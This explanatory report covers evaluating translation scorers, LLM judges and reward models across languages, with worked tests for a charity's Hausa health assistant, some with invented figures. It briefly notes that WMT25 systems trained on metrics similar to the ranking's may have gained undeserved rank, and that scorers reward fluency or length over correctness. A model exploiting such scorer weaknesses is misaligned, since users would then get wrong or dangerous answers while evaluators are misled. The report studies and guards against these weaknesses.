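Kanojia, Fomicheva and colleagues (2021), in *Pushing the Right Buttons*, damaged good translations on purpose and checked whether QE scores fell. They used machine translations into English from Russian, Romanian, Estonian, Sinhala and Nepali. They kept only those with a human score above 0.7 out of 1, because damaging a translation that is already bad may not make it worse. This left 1,245 translations from Russian but only 100 from Nepali.

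They then made one type of change at a time. Six types, such as removing punctuation or changing capital letters, should preserve the meaning. Eight others, such as deleting "not" or replacing a word at random, should alter it. For random changes, they averaged the scores of 20 versions of each sentence. A good QE system should give lower scores to the translations with altered meanings.

The table shows two examples from MonoTransQuest, one of the five systems they tested.

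| Translation | Score |
|---|---|
| From Russian, unedited | 0.83 |
| "had not intended" changed to "had intended" | 0.82 |
| "widespread outrage" changed to "widespread Ferris" | 0.80 |
| Several words replaced with supposed antonyms | 0.76 |
| From Romanian, unedited | 0.81 |
| Punctuation removed | 0.79 |
| Punctuation marks replaced at random | 0.69 |

Wrong punctuation lowered the Romanian sentence's score by 12 points, while reversing what a man said about his own intentions lowered the Russian sentence's score by only one. Each result comes from a single sentence, and MonoTransQuest uses a separate model for each language pair. The best systems were generally sensitive to changes of meaning and robust to harmless ones, but they did not properly detect missing negations.

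Negation may be the fairest of these tests, because "He had intended to offend" is good English and a scorer can tell it is wrong only by checking the source. "Widespread Ferris" is odd English, so a scorer could mark it down without looking at the source. Some of the systems' apparent sensitivity to meaning may therefore be sensitivity to fluency.

Kanojia and colleagues also found that the systems that best separated the two groups of edits tended to agree best with human ratings. They suggest using such edits to compare QE systems when no human ratings exist, which would help with low-resource languages. But they edited only English text, and the method requires a person or program that can edit the target language reliably.

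The systems in that study are at least five years old, and recent LLM judges are much better at finding severe errors, at least in a major language. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three professional linguists mark errors in 600 English–Russian translations. They used two linguists' marks as the standard and tested the third linguist against it alongside the judges. The third linguist found 65.3% of the severe errors. GPT-5.4 found 45.0% with a widely used prompt and 74.7% with the researchers' own design. A combination of three models found 82.0%, and its reports of severe errors were also correct slightly more often than the linguist's.

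GPT-5.2 detected errors slightly less well when its prompt included examples based on ordinary WMT annotations than when it included no examples, but examples that several experts had agreed on improved its detection. The charity's LLM judge has five rated Hausa answers in its prompt, so both nurses should agree on those ratings before anyone relies on them. The Russian results are a reason to try a recent LLM in Hausa, but they can't show how many errors it would find.

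### Drift and invented text

A translation can also start correctly and then add content that isn't in the source. In "We don't speak Italian. Most people here learned French at school", the first sentence accurately translates the Italian sentence from WMT25, but the second is invented. CoDrift, a WMT25 challenge set, has 3,326 items of this kind in three language pairs. Its developers used a language model to produce several versions for each source, varying the length of the added text and how close it stayed to the topic.

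Lavie and colleagues report that CometKiwi, MetricX and ReMedy often give high scores to translations that start faithfully and then drift from the source. They don't give failure rates for each scorer, so it is unclear how often this happens or which scorer is worst. A plausible cause is that the opening matches the source well and the rest is fluent, so little would lower the score unless the scorer checks that every part of the translation has a counterpart in the source.

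Language models drift in ordinary writing as well. *Know When To Stop* (2024) proposes a drift score based on the point in a paragraph that best separates correct facts from incorrect ones. A paragraph scores high if it is mostly right before that point and mostly wrong after it. For example, a health answer could give the right recipe for the sugar-and-salt drink and then the wrong advice on how long to keep it. A nurse who checks only the opening would miss the error, and a scorer might too.

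Many of the Maasai translations at WMT25 were invented almost from the start, and raters had little trouble recognising them. Lavie and colleagues tested whether scorers could also recognise translations that people had scored below 10 out of 100, but Maasai was not among the six languages in that analysis. The table shows F1, calculated here on whole translations instead of marked text, using the best cut-off for each scorer.

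| | English–Icelandic | English–Estonian |
|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 46% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | 23% |
| CometKiwi | 41% | 14% |
| Translation-only scorer | 41% | 13% |
| Source-only scorer | 26% | 14% |

CometKiwi was practically no better than the translation-only scorer at finding the worst translations. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a second human rater, though people often disagreed about which translations were this bad. The test doesn't separate hallucinations from other severe errors, so it is only indirect evidence of how well these scorers detect hallucinations.

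### What carries over to reward models

Training puts less pressure on reward models than on QE systems to learn which inputs are hard, because any part of a reward model's score that depends only on the question cancels out. A preference for fluent or long answers does not cancel out, and it lowers the training loss when raters tend to choose such answers.

Training on comparisons is not enough to stop a model from rewarding fluent output with the wrong content. ReMedy was trained this way, and it often gave high scores to translations that strayed from the source's meaning. This is evidence about the training method, but because ReMedy judges translations, it doesn't show whether the same problem occurs with answers to questions.

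The closest evidence from other tasks is about automatic scorers for summaries and dialogue. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022) found that learned scorers may agree with people partly because they rely on features that correlate with quality but are not part of it. Early results suggested that controlling for those features made the scorers more robust.

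The word-count model in *Reuse Your Rewards* predicted nearly two-thirds of the variation in the reward models' scores. Word counts cannot distinguish the charity's two sugar-and-salt recipes, because swapping the amounts changes only the order of the words. A reward model could still detect the swap, since word counts don't explain the rest of the variation, but the result is a reason to test whether it does.

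None of these studies measured whether a reward model detects a wrong dose in Hausa. The model might miss the error, and miss it more often than in English, but this is an inference from the results on translation and cross-lingual transfer.

The hidden-input test is harder to interpret for a reward model than for a translation scorer. A scorer that sees only the translation cannot check it against the source. But a reward model that sees only the answer can still mark down six teaspoons of salt per litre as dangerous, if the answer mentions that the drink is for a child. It can therefore do well without the question for a good reason (medical knowledge) or a bad one (a preference for good prose). The charity needs one test of whether the model detects factual errors and another of whether its scores depend on the question.

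### Building minimal pairs in Hausa

The charity tests for facts by pairing a correct answer with a copy that contains one dangerous change. It starts from answers that both nurses called safe and scored highly, for the same reason that Kanojia and colleagues started from good translations. Useful changes include swapping two amounts, moving a decimal point in a dose and reversing an instruction.

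Deleting one word can reverse the meaning of some Hausa sentences. "Kada ku ba jariri ruwa" means "Do not give the baby water", which is correct advice for a baby under six months. Without "kada", the sentence is equally good Hausa but means "Give the baby water".

Other negations are harder to remove. Hausa often puts "ba" both before and after the words it negates, and "ba" can also mean "give". In "Ba za a ba shi magani ba" ("He will not be given medicine"), the first and last "ba" are the negation and the middle one is the verb. A script that deleted every "ba", as Kanojia and colleagues deleted "no" and "not", would leave a broken sentence. A scorer could then lower its score because of the bad grammar and appear to have detected the change in meaning.

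Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026) automatically generate test pairs for whole documents and filter them for quality, but only for translation from English into French, Spanish and German. An LLM could draft the charity's changes in the same way, as long as a Hausa speaker checks every one. A nurse should also confirm that the changed answer is unsafe. The charity can also show both versions to a Hausa speaker who doesn't know which is the original and ask only which reads better. If the speaker usually picks the original, the edits have made the writing worse.

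The charity also needs harmless edits for comparison, such as misspelling a word in the correct answer or changing a male health worker ("ma'aikacin lafiya") to a female one ("ma'aikaciyar lafiya"). The gender change is worth including because GAMBIT+, another WMT25 challenge set, found that every scorer in its analysis scored masculine and feminine translations differently even though the source gave no gender. The average gap was under 4% for some scorers and over 100% for one.

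The charity then translates each pair into English, checks that the error survived, and calculates the gap in both languages:

gap = score of correct answer − score of changed answer

Subtracting one score in a pair from the other cancels any constant that the question adds to both. But scores may also be more spread out in one language than in the other. In the invented scores for the sugar-and-salt recipes, the reward model's gap was 2.1 in English and 0.6 in Hausa. If ordinary answers to the same question typically differ by 1.4 points in English and 0.6 in Hausa, the gaps are 1.5 and 1.0 times the usual difference, and the model looks less weak in Hausa than it did from the raw scores. *XQ-MEval* goes further for translation metrics by using translations of equal quality to align the distribution of scores across languages.

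Suppose the charity tests 20 pairs for each type of edit and gets these invented results from the reward model. The gaps are average score differences, given as multiples of the usual score difference between answers.

| Edit | Correct answer preferred, English | Correct answer preferred, Hausa | Gap, English | Gap, Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts swapped or dose changed | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
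| Negation removed | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| One word misspelled | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In Hausa, the reward model lowers an answer's score more for a spelling mistake than for a dangerous dose. Random guessing would get at least 13 of 20 right about 13% of the time, so the charity has no good evidence that the model detects wrong amounts in Hausa. It does detect them in English, which suggests that its weakness is in Hausa rather than in medical knowledge. Failure in both languages would suggest that it lacked the medical knowledge or gave little weight to numbers.

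A harder version of the test pairs the misspelled correct answer with the cleanly written dangerous one. Writing quality and correctness then favor different answers, as they may in real use, and this reward model would probably give the dangerous answer the higher score more than half the time.

The charity can test for drift with the same answers by keeping the first half and replacing the rest with fluent text from elsewhere. Following CoDrift, it should vary the replacement's length and how close it is to the topic. Raters need to check these pairs carefully, because extra material is always an error in a translation but can improve an answer. For example, after the recipe for a rehydration drink, a paragraph on handwashing is sensible advice, but one on storing maize is drift.

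### Checking that the question matters

Some answers are right for one parent and dangerous for another. The usual zinc dose for a child with diarrhoea is 20 mg a day, but a baby under six months should get 10 mg. The charity can pair both answers with both questions, so that each answer is right once and wrong once. These are the reward model's scores (invented):

| Question | Answer: 20 mg | Answer: 10 mg |
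|---|---|---|
| My two-year-old has diarrhoea | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| My four-month-old has diarrhoea | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The reward model prefers 20 mg both times and gets one of the two pairs right. A scorer that ignored the question would always score exactly 50% on such a test, however well it judged the writing. To measure how much the question affects the preference, the charity can subtract one row's difference from the other's:

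(1.6 − 1.1) − (1.9 − 1.5) = 0.1

The constant for each question cancels out, and so does any tendency to score one answer higher regardless of the question. A scorer that never used the question would therefore get 0. Here the child's age has hardly any effect.

The charity extends the check to the 200 pairs that the nurses have already rated by adding an answer-only baseline, which scores the answers without their real question. A blank question could confuse a reward model that never saw one in training, so the charity replaces each question with one from another parent and scores both answers again. It also tries a rule that always prefers the longer answer, since length alone beat some of the reward models in *Reuse Your Rewards*. The table shows the share of pairs on which each method agrees with the nurses (the numbers are invented, and ties count as half).

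| Scorer | Right question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 70% | 66% |
| General-purpose LLM | 75% | 58% |
| Longer answer wins | 61% | 61% |

The reward model scores 66% with the right question, only 9 points above the length rule, and does almost as well with the wrong one. Some of that score could come from recognising medical errors in the answers alone, but the results on swapped amounts make that unlikely in Hausa. The LLM loses most of its advantage over guessing when the question is wrong, so its agreement with the nurses depends much more on whether an answer fits the question. That is a better reason to prefer the LLM than its 5-point lead over the reward model, which was too small to settle the choice. The charity still has to run the LLM on the pairs with changed doses before relying on it to stop dangerous answers.

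## Testing for the wrong language, dialect or script

An answer can be correct and well written but useless to the parent who asked, because it is in English. The charity's tests so far would miss this, since both answers in each pair its scorers compared were in the same language. Translation researchers ran into this problem at WMT25, where several systems wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script and the automatic ranking didn't screen them out.

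### What happened at WMT25

In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) had more entries than people could rate, so they used an automatic ranking, with 1 as the best rank, to pick about 18 systems per language pair for human evaluation. For most pairs, the ranking combined five scorers: two LLM judges, two trained metrics that used references, and a larger version of CometKiwi.

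One target language was Egyptian Arabic, the everyday speech of Egypt. Many systems instead produced Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that newspapers use across the Arab world.

| System | Automatic rank | Human score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Wenyiil | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Algharb | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.7 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 8.6 | 74.0 |

Human raters gave nine systems average scores below 4, including the four with the highest automatic ranks. Some had been trained on metrics similar to those used for the ranking, which may have improved their ranks. But the ranking failed even though the prompt for its two LLM judges named the target language. GPT-4.1 ranked the Egyptian Arabic systems accurately when Lavie's team used it alone, so the other scorers may have outweighed it here. Many Egyptians can read Modern Standard Arabic, so the scores near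 zero probably reflect the wrong variety more than a loss of meaning.

Systems translating into Bhojpuri, a north Indian language related to Hindi, sometimes produced a mixture of languages. The organisers had no scorer they trusted for Bhojpuri, so they ranked systems by chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words. IRB-MT scored 11.4 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 11.5 on chrF++, but people gave them 59.6 and 1.7. The paper doesn't say what was wrong with Shy-hunyuan-MT's output, but text that is partly Hindi would still share many short runs of characters with a Bhojpuri reference.

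The Serbian task asked for Cyrillic, but one system wrote entirely in Latin letters and another, UvA-MT, used them for 95.7% of its words. Serbian speakers read both scripts easily, and the raters were inconsistent in how heavily they penalized the Latin script. Some marked every word as an error, and their scores for such passages ranged from 10 to 90. When one researcher re-rated 40 documents, UvA-MT scored about the same as Claude 4, which the official ratings had placed 14 points ahead.

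### Detecting the worst translations

Lavie and colleagues call a translation catastrophic if people scored it below 10. They tested whether scorers can find these translations in Icelandic and Estonian, as reported above, and in three languages where the wrong language, dialect or script was a critical problem. The table shows F1 at each scorer's best threshold.

| | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
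|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% |
| CometKiwi | 84% | 58% | 55% |
| Translation-only scorer | 80% | 54% | 32% |
| Source-only scorer | 76% | 18% | 8% |

The Arabic figures look good until one works out what a scorer could get for no effort. Suppose a share p of the translations is catastrophic and a scorer flags everything. Its recall is 1 and its precision is p, so

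F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

One possible threshold flags every translation, so no scorer can fall below this floor at its best threshold. The source-only scorer, which never reads the translation, got 76% in Arabic, which fits a p of about 0.61. That value is plausible because nearly half of the systems averaged below 4, and several others had middling averages that could come from a mix of good and useless translations. Nineteen of the 45 scorers got exactly 76% and Claude 4 got 77%, so they did practically no better than flagging every translation.

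The lowest results for any scorer were 18% in Bhojpuri and 7% in Serbian. The floors can't be higher than these results, so at most about 10% of the Bhojpuri translations and 4% of the Serbian ones were catastrophic. GPT-4.1's 74% in Serbian is therefore a much better result than its 84% in Arabic. Still, the second human rater did better than both LLM judges in all three languages.

CometKiwi's 84% in Arabic is odd, because the metric ranked the Egyptian Arabic systems almost backwards. Its best threshold may have flagged translations with high scores instead of low ones. Lavie and colleagues don't say whether they allowed this. They also chose each threshold using the human ratings, which a team without ratings couldn't do.

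### Why the wrong language can score well

CometKiwi's input doesn't specify which language the translation should be in. Cross-lingual transfer relies on sentences with the same meaning having similar vectors across languages, so a faithful English translation can have a vector much like that of a faithful Chinese one.

Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) tested this in *MSLC25*, a WMT25 challenge set, on 18 Japanese passages meant for translation into Chinese. They gave scorers an English translation of each passage and a version that mixed English and Chinese but kept the full meaning. CometKiwi scored the English higher in 17 of the 18 cases and MetricX-25 in 16. A scorer based on a prompted language model, mr7.2.1, scored the mixture higher every time. How to score mixed text is debatable, but only the mixture would be of any use to a Chinese reader who knows no English.

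A plain copy of the source seems easier to detect. When Kocmi and colleagues ran the larger CometKiwi, human translations averaged 0.55 and untranslated source texts averaged 0.23. When the first half was a copy of the source and the second half a proper translation, the score was 0.38, close to the 0.41 for the second half alone, so the copied half did not raise the score. This doesn't necessarily contradict *MSLC25*, because the English there was a good translation rather than a copy, and the two tests used different versions of CometKiwi.

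Labelling the variety may not help either. Knowles and colleagues scored 20 Czech-to-English translations in British and American spelling, labelling the target as English, British English or American English. The label didn't change which spelling any scorer rated higher. With so few examples this is only weak evidence, but a team shouldn't assume that a scorer uses a dialect code just because it accepts one.

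They also tried empty translations. MetricX-25 scored them around the middle of its range, and mr7.2.1 scored some of them in the top half when the source was a full passage. A chat assistant can return a blank answer after a technical fault, so the charity should include a few blanks in its tests.

A change of script can also make a scorer less accurate, even when the wording stays the same. *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts* (2026) converted translations in five Indian languages into Latin letters. COMET's correlation with human ratings fell by 0.19 to 0.39, while string-matching metrics hardly changed. If the charity offered answers in Ajami, it couldn't rely on agreement figures measured on Hausa in Latin letters.

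### What LLM judges and reward models do

The question gives a reward model a clue that a translation scorer lacks, since the answer should normally be in the same language. But the reward model may not have learned to use it. If both answers in every training comparison were in the language of the question, nothing in training would have taught the model to score an answer lower for being in a different language.

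The evidence closest to the charity's case comes from *Judging the Judges* (2026), which used LLM judges to grade answers to HealthBench, a set of health questions with written grading criteria. In early checks, English answers to Spanish questions often scored higher than Spanish answers. The criteria were in English, and translating them into Spanish raised the average grade of the Spanish answers. The paper gives no figures for this and limits its main tests to English to avoid the problem. An English answer to a Hausa question could get the same unearned advantage.

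Not all judges prefer English, though. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had LLM judges choose between an English answer and one in another language. When the question was in that language, some judges, such as Aya Expanse 32B, almost always chose the English answer, while others almost always chose the one in the same language as the question. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) tested four judges in English and Chinese. Changing the language reversed 10.7% to 14.4% of their preferences. But when they compared an answer with its translation and didn't call a tie, all four chose the Chinese version more often.

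The judge's instructions also affect whether it penalises answers in the wrong language. The first rule of the judge prompt in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) is that the answer must be in the language of the instruction, unless the user asks for another. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) instead tells its judge not to penalise a different language if the central fact is right, so it needs a separate label for language. Both designs are sensible, but a team that reused the second prompt without noticing this instruction would let English answers through.

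Trained reward models usually don't take such instructions. The four in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), for instance, received only the prompt and the answer. The charity could add "Answer in Hausa" to each question before scoring, but it would have to test whether that changes the scores.

### Language confusion in chat models

How much this matters depends on how often the assistant answers in the wrong language. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) calls this failure language confusion and distinguishes three levels: the wrong language can appear in the whole response, in some lines, or only in single words and phrases. Llama and Mistral models of the time had severe problems in many languages. Command R and OpenAI models did much better when the prompt and the answer were in the same language, but even the best models were unreliable when prompted in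 one language to answer in another. An assistant with English instructions and Hausa users could have similar trouble.

People also mix languages on purpose. A Hausa-speaking nurse, for example, might well use an English drug name. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) separates this natural mixing from a model's abrupt, unintended switches, but an automatic count of English words doesn't distinguish between them.

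*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined Qwen3-8B's token predictions at the points where it switched to the wrong language, using text chosen to trigger the problem. The wrong-language token was the most likely one 57% of the time, so always choosing the most likely token wouldn't prevent the error. A token in the right language was among the three most likely 99% of the time. The proposed fix is to block tokens from unwanted groups of languages. This is easiest when the languages use different scripts, so keeping English out of Hausa would be harder than keeping it out of Arabic.

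### Checking language and script separately

The charity shouldn't leave any of this to its scorers. A program can easily check the script by counting how many letters belong to each alphabet. The check should allow some letters from the wrong alphabet, because even the Serbian systems that followed the instructions wrote 1% to 3% of their words in Latin letters, mostly web addresses and names.

Checking which language an output is in requires a language identifier, a small classifier that can make large mistakes. Kocmi and colleagues ran one called fastText on the WMT25 translations and flagged a system if more than 10% of its outputs seemed to be in the wrong language. This flagged 13 systems for Serbian in Latin script, often because fastText classified the text as Croatian or Bosnian. When the researchers converted the same text to Cyrillic, fastText classified it as Serbian. The flags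 for Marathi were more often correct, since some of those outputs were partly or mostly Hindi. The researchers list Marathi among the most problematic languages with only six systems flagged, but they don't list Egyptian Arabic, where nine systems averaged below 4, so the check probably missed much of the Modern Standard Arabic.

The error rate therefore has to come from the target language. Suppose the charity runs an identifier on the 200 answers its nurses have confirmed are in Hausa, and it wrongly flags 6, or 3%. The charity also makes 25 English answers and 25 that switch to English halfway. The identifier catches all of the first group and 17 of the second (all numbers invented). If 20 of every 1,000 real answers had one of these faults, split evenly between the two kinds, the results would be roughly:

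| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or mixed language | 17 | 3 |
| Hausa | 29 | 951 |

Only 17 of the 46 alarms would be real, so someone should read the flagged answers before the charity discards them. Checking each sentence separately would catch more of the mixed answers but also raise more false alarms, because a short text gives identifiers less evidence.

Language identifiers probably can't reliably distinguish Kano Hausa from Sokoto Hausa, so the charity needs speakers of both to read a sample. It should ask them "Is this in Hausa that your patients would understand?" separately from any question about quality. Otherwise the nurses might penalise an unfamiliar dialect as unevenly as the Serbian raters penalised Latin script. More data is available for Arabic. *AlexandriaX 2026* (2026), a shared task on translation into Arabic dialects, includes about 1,400 translations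 in five dialects, including Egyptian, with errors marked in six categories. One category covers sociolinguistic errors, and those annotations could help train a detector for the wrong variety.

The language check also has to come before the scoring. The charity has a Hausa speaker translate 20 good answers into English, then has its scorers choose between each original and its translation. The reward model picks the English version 16 times. The general-purpose LLM picks it 9 times, but never when its prompt requires an answer in Hausa. These results are also invented. If the assistant wrote several answers and the reward model picked the best without a language check first, it would often pick an English one.

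## Comparing scores across languages and setting thresholds

The charity now wants a threshold, so that parents only receive answers that score high enough. A partner organisation already screens English answers with the same reward model and has offered its threshold. The charity can safely use it only if a score means the same quality in both languages, and its tests so far can't show this. Even in the test where the reward model preferred English versions of good answers, the question stayed in Hausa, whereas parents who use the partner's service also ask in English.

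### How a shared threshold can be unfair

Suppose the scores of English answers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Hausa answers of the same quality score half a standard deviation higher. The partner's threshold is the English median, which is 0, so half of the English answers pass. The share of Hausa answers that pass is

P(score > 0) = Φ(0.5) = 0.69

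where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. The threshold accepts 50% of English answers and 69% of equally good Hausa ones.

The shift doesn't change pairwise accuracy. Two Hausa answers that would have scored 0.2 and −0.3 without it now score 0.7 and 0.2. The better one still leads by 0.5, but both now pass the threshold when only one should.

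A strict threshold makes the difference proportionally larger. If the partner sets its threshold so that only 5% of unsafe English answers pass, the same shift lets through 13% of unsafe Hausa answers. A shift in the other direction would hold back good Hausa answers instead.

### Results from 23 languages

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (July 2026), Zhou, Resck and colleagues tested whether such shifts occur in practice. They gave four reward models and four LLM judges, all from 2024 and 2025, the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using M-RewardBench and its English original. The LLM judges graded answers from 1 to 5.

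All eight gave significantly different average scores to different languages. The judges' averages ranged from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi, with English at 3.25. The reward models gave Greek, Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi the highest averages and English the lowest. They tended to give higher scores to languages with less text online. The rank correlation between a language's average reward score and its share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, was −0.81. The judges showed the same pattern more weakly.

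The researchers then applied one threshold, the median score for each model and task, to every language. The gap between the most and least accepted languages reached 43 percentage points for the reward models. That figure seems to be an average over the four models, because one of them, Skywork-LLaMA-8B, had a gap of 44 points on safety questions, accepting 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, those two rates would require a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations, more than twice the shift in the example above.

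The model's pairwise accuracy on those questions was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, which barely reveals the problem. One question asked why free speech leads to hate speech. An answer that accepted this premise scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so the threshold rejected only the English version. In both languages, the model correctly gave a higher score to an answer that challenged the premise.

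A follow-up with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B as judges found acceptance gaps of 14 to 33 points. Both models date from 2025 and, although the paper calls them frontier models, are far behind the best models of late 2026, which may show smaller gaps.

The charity can't tell from these results how large its own shift is. The paper classes all 23 languages as high- or mid-resource, and none is African. Indonesian, a mid-resource language, tied with English and Chinese for the lowest average reward score. Most of the highest-scoring languages also use non-Latin scripts, so script could explain part of the pattern. Hausa, like Indonesian, is normally written in Latin letters.

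The shift also depends on the scorer and the task. On reasoning questions, Skywork-Gemma gave English the highest average score of the 23 languages, the reverse of the general pattern. Across languages, the average scores of two reward models built on the same Llama model had a correlation of 0.59, and some pairs of unrelated scorers had correlations near zero. The shift measured for one scorer is therefore a poor predictor of the shift for another.

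### Generous scores or weaker judgement

The score averages come only from the worse answer in each pair, which Zhou and colleagues chose because these answers' scores were more spread out. This leaves two possible explanations. The scorers may give every answer a higher score in a lower-resource language, or they may be worse at telling good answers from bad, so that bad answers score too high and good ones too low. MM-Eval found the second pattern in LLM judges.

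The paper's tables contain signs of both. URM, one of the reward models, scored the worse chat answers much higher in Hebrew than in English, but its pairwise accuracy on chat also fell from 97% to 56%, barely better than chance. BTRM-Qwen also scored the worse answers higher in Arabic than in English, but its accuracy was nearly the same (97% in Arabic and 98% in English), so lenient scoring is a more natural explanation there.

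Most of M-RewardBench is machine-translated, although the paper describes it as professionally translated. Clumsy translation should lower scores if the scorer detects it, so it probably didn't produce the higher scores. The LLM judges also received their instructions in the language they were judging, and small differences between the translated instructions could have changed their grades. The reward models had no instructions, so this can't explain the shifts in their scores.

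### Does uncertainty explain the shift?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model has a less strict idea of a good answer in a language it knows less well, and so gives higher scores when it is unsure. They measured uncertainty by how surprising each answer was to the language model underneath the reward model:

surprise = −(log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + …)

Each P is the probability the model gave to the next token, given the question and the tokens before it. Languages with more surprising answers had higher average scores across the reward models, with a rank correlation of 0.81. For individual reward models, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.67.

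Uncertainty doesn't fully explain the differences in scores between languages, though. The researchers fitted a regression that predicted scores from surprise, then added a separate constant for each language. The constants significantly improved the fit in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, so language helped predict scores even after accounting for surprise.

If uncertainty alone raised scores, more surprising answers should also score higher than less surprising ones within a single language, such as Hindi. On the harder chat questions, BTRM-Qwen scored the more surprising answers higher in all 23 languages, but URM scored them lower in all 23.

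One weakness of the measure is that it adds up surprise over tokens, and unfamiliar languages break into more tokens. For URM, the total was 2.6 times as high in Hebrew as in English, but the average per token was almost the same (34.0 and 33.5). Total surprise is therefore nearly proportional to the number of tokens, so a reward model that favours long answers could produce the same correlation.

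Those averages are also implausibly high. A model that guessed at random among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would average about 12, so the calculation may contain an error.

A test with two of the LLM judges, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, provides better evidence. The researchers sampled five written judgements of each answer from each judge and measured how much they differed in meaning. Each judge's judgements varied more in the languages it scored higher, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.65. Across individual answers, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.24. Uncertainty probably plays some part in the higher scores, but a team can't use it to correct the score of a particular answer.

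### Why translation scorers may err in the other direction

Lavie and colleagues, who organised the WMT25 evaluation, expect the opposite bias in translation. They say trained scorers tend to follow the distribution of quality across languages, and so are likely to give lower scores to translations into low-resource languages. They cite earlier work for this claim and did not test it at WMT25.

Real translations differ in quality between languages. At WMT25, many translations into well-resourced languages were close to perfect, unlike those into Maasai. A lower average score for Maasai may therefore reflect worse translations, and is unfair only if good Maasai translations score too low. Zhou and colleagues kept the content the same in every language, so the quality of the original answers can't explain the score gaps they found.

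Training may also affect the two kinds of scorer differently. If most rated translations into a language are bad, a scorer trained by regression, such as CometKiwi, can reduce its error by predicting low scores for that language in general. It would then score a good translation too low. A reward model trained on comparisons can't reduce its error this way, because its training doesn't fix the general level of its scores. Its scores for Hausa can therefore settle too high or too low.

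*XQ-MEval* provides a controlled test for translation metrics. It starts with 102 English sentences that have good human translations into nine languages, including Lao and Sinhala. GPT-4o inserted serious errors into the translations, and native speakers checked the errors. This makes it possible to compare translations with the same number of serious errors, from none to five, across all nine languages.

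For most metrics, scores differed more between languages as translation quality fell. For the 2023 version of CometKiwi, the standard deviation between languages was 6% of the average score for translations with one error and 19% for those with five. The 2022 version varied much less, at 2% and 4%. The xCOMET metric scored most of the languages on a similar scale, but not Lao, Sinhala or German. German is one of the best-resourced languages in the set, so the amount of available text can't fully explain these differences.

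To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to run regression-trained scorers and reward models on the same parallel material, with good and bad versions of each item. If reward models scored both versions higher in Hausa and regression-trained scorers scored both lower, the training method would be the likely cause. If the bad versions scored higher and the good ones lower, the cause would be weaker judgement. Scoring the same Hausa text in Latin letters and in Ajami would help separate the effect of the language from the effect of its tokens.

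Controlled tests can't show how much of a score gap between real outputs in different languages reflects a difference in quality. To measure that, researchers also need human ratings of real outputs on a scale that means the same thing in every language.

### Giving each language its own threshold

The simplest correction is to measure how far each language's average score lies from the overall average and subtract the difference:

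offset for a language = average score in that language − average score in all languages

Subtracting the offset from every Hausa score has the same effect as raising the Hausa threshold by that amount. The table shows how this affected the acceptance gaps, in percentage points, of the four reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

| Task | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
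| Harder chat | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |

The gap shrank by 60.9% on average. The paper also reports that the offsets removed all the variation between the languages' average scores, but subtracting each language's average does that by definition. The researchers seem to have calculated the offsets from the same answers they tested them on, so the improvement on new answers may be a little smaller.

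An offset can't correct for differences in the spread of scores, which was widest in English and narrowest in Persian, Turkish and Hindi. It also can't help when a scorer treats particular answers differently in different languages, which accounted for about 19% of the remaining variation. Separate thresholds depend on identifying the language, which is unreliable when a text mixes languages.

Two languages can have the same acceptance rate even when more of the accepted answers are unsafe in one of them. Suppose half of the answers in each language are safe, and the scores for safe and unsafe answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In English, safe answers average 2 and unsafe ones 0. In Hausa, where the scorer is worse at telling them apart, they average 1.8 and 1. If 0.4 is subtracted from each Hausa score and the threshold is 1 in both languages, half of the answers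 are accepted in each, but about 16% of the accepted answers are unsafe in English and 34% in Hausa.

| | Safe answers accepted | Unsafe answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| English | 84% | 16% |
| Hausa, no offset | 79% | 50% |
| Hausa, with offset | 66% | 34% |

With the offset, the scorer accepts half of the answers in each language, so the acceptance gap disappears. But unsafe Hausa answers are still twice as likely to pass as unsafe English ones, and safe Hausa answers are more likely to fail than safe English ones. The charity therefore needs to compare the two languages' acceptance rates separately for safe and unsafe answers.

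Offsets calculated from real outputs can also hide real differences in quality between languages. If the assistant's Hausa answers are worse, making the average scores equal lets more bad answers through. Ranking within each language has the same problem. At WMT25, an entry called rankedCOMET converted COMET's scores to ranks within each language pair. As expected, its segment-level accuracy was the same as ordinary COMET's (0.539), since that measure only compares translations of the same text. But a team that accepted the top 30% in every language would accept 30% of the Maasai translations, however bad they were.

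*XQ-MEval* avoids this by calculating its corrections from translations with known numbers of errors. For each language, it subtracts the average score μ and divides by the standard deviation σ:

corrected score = (score − μ) / σ

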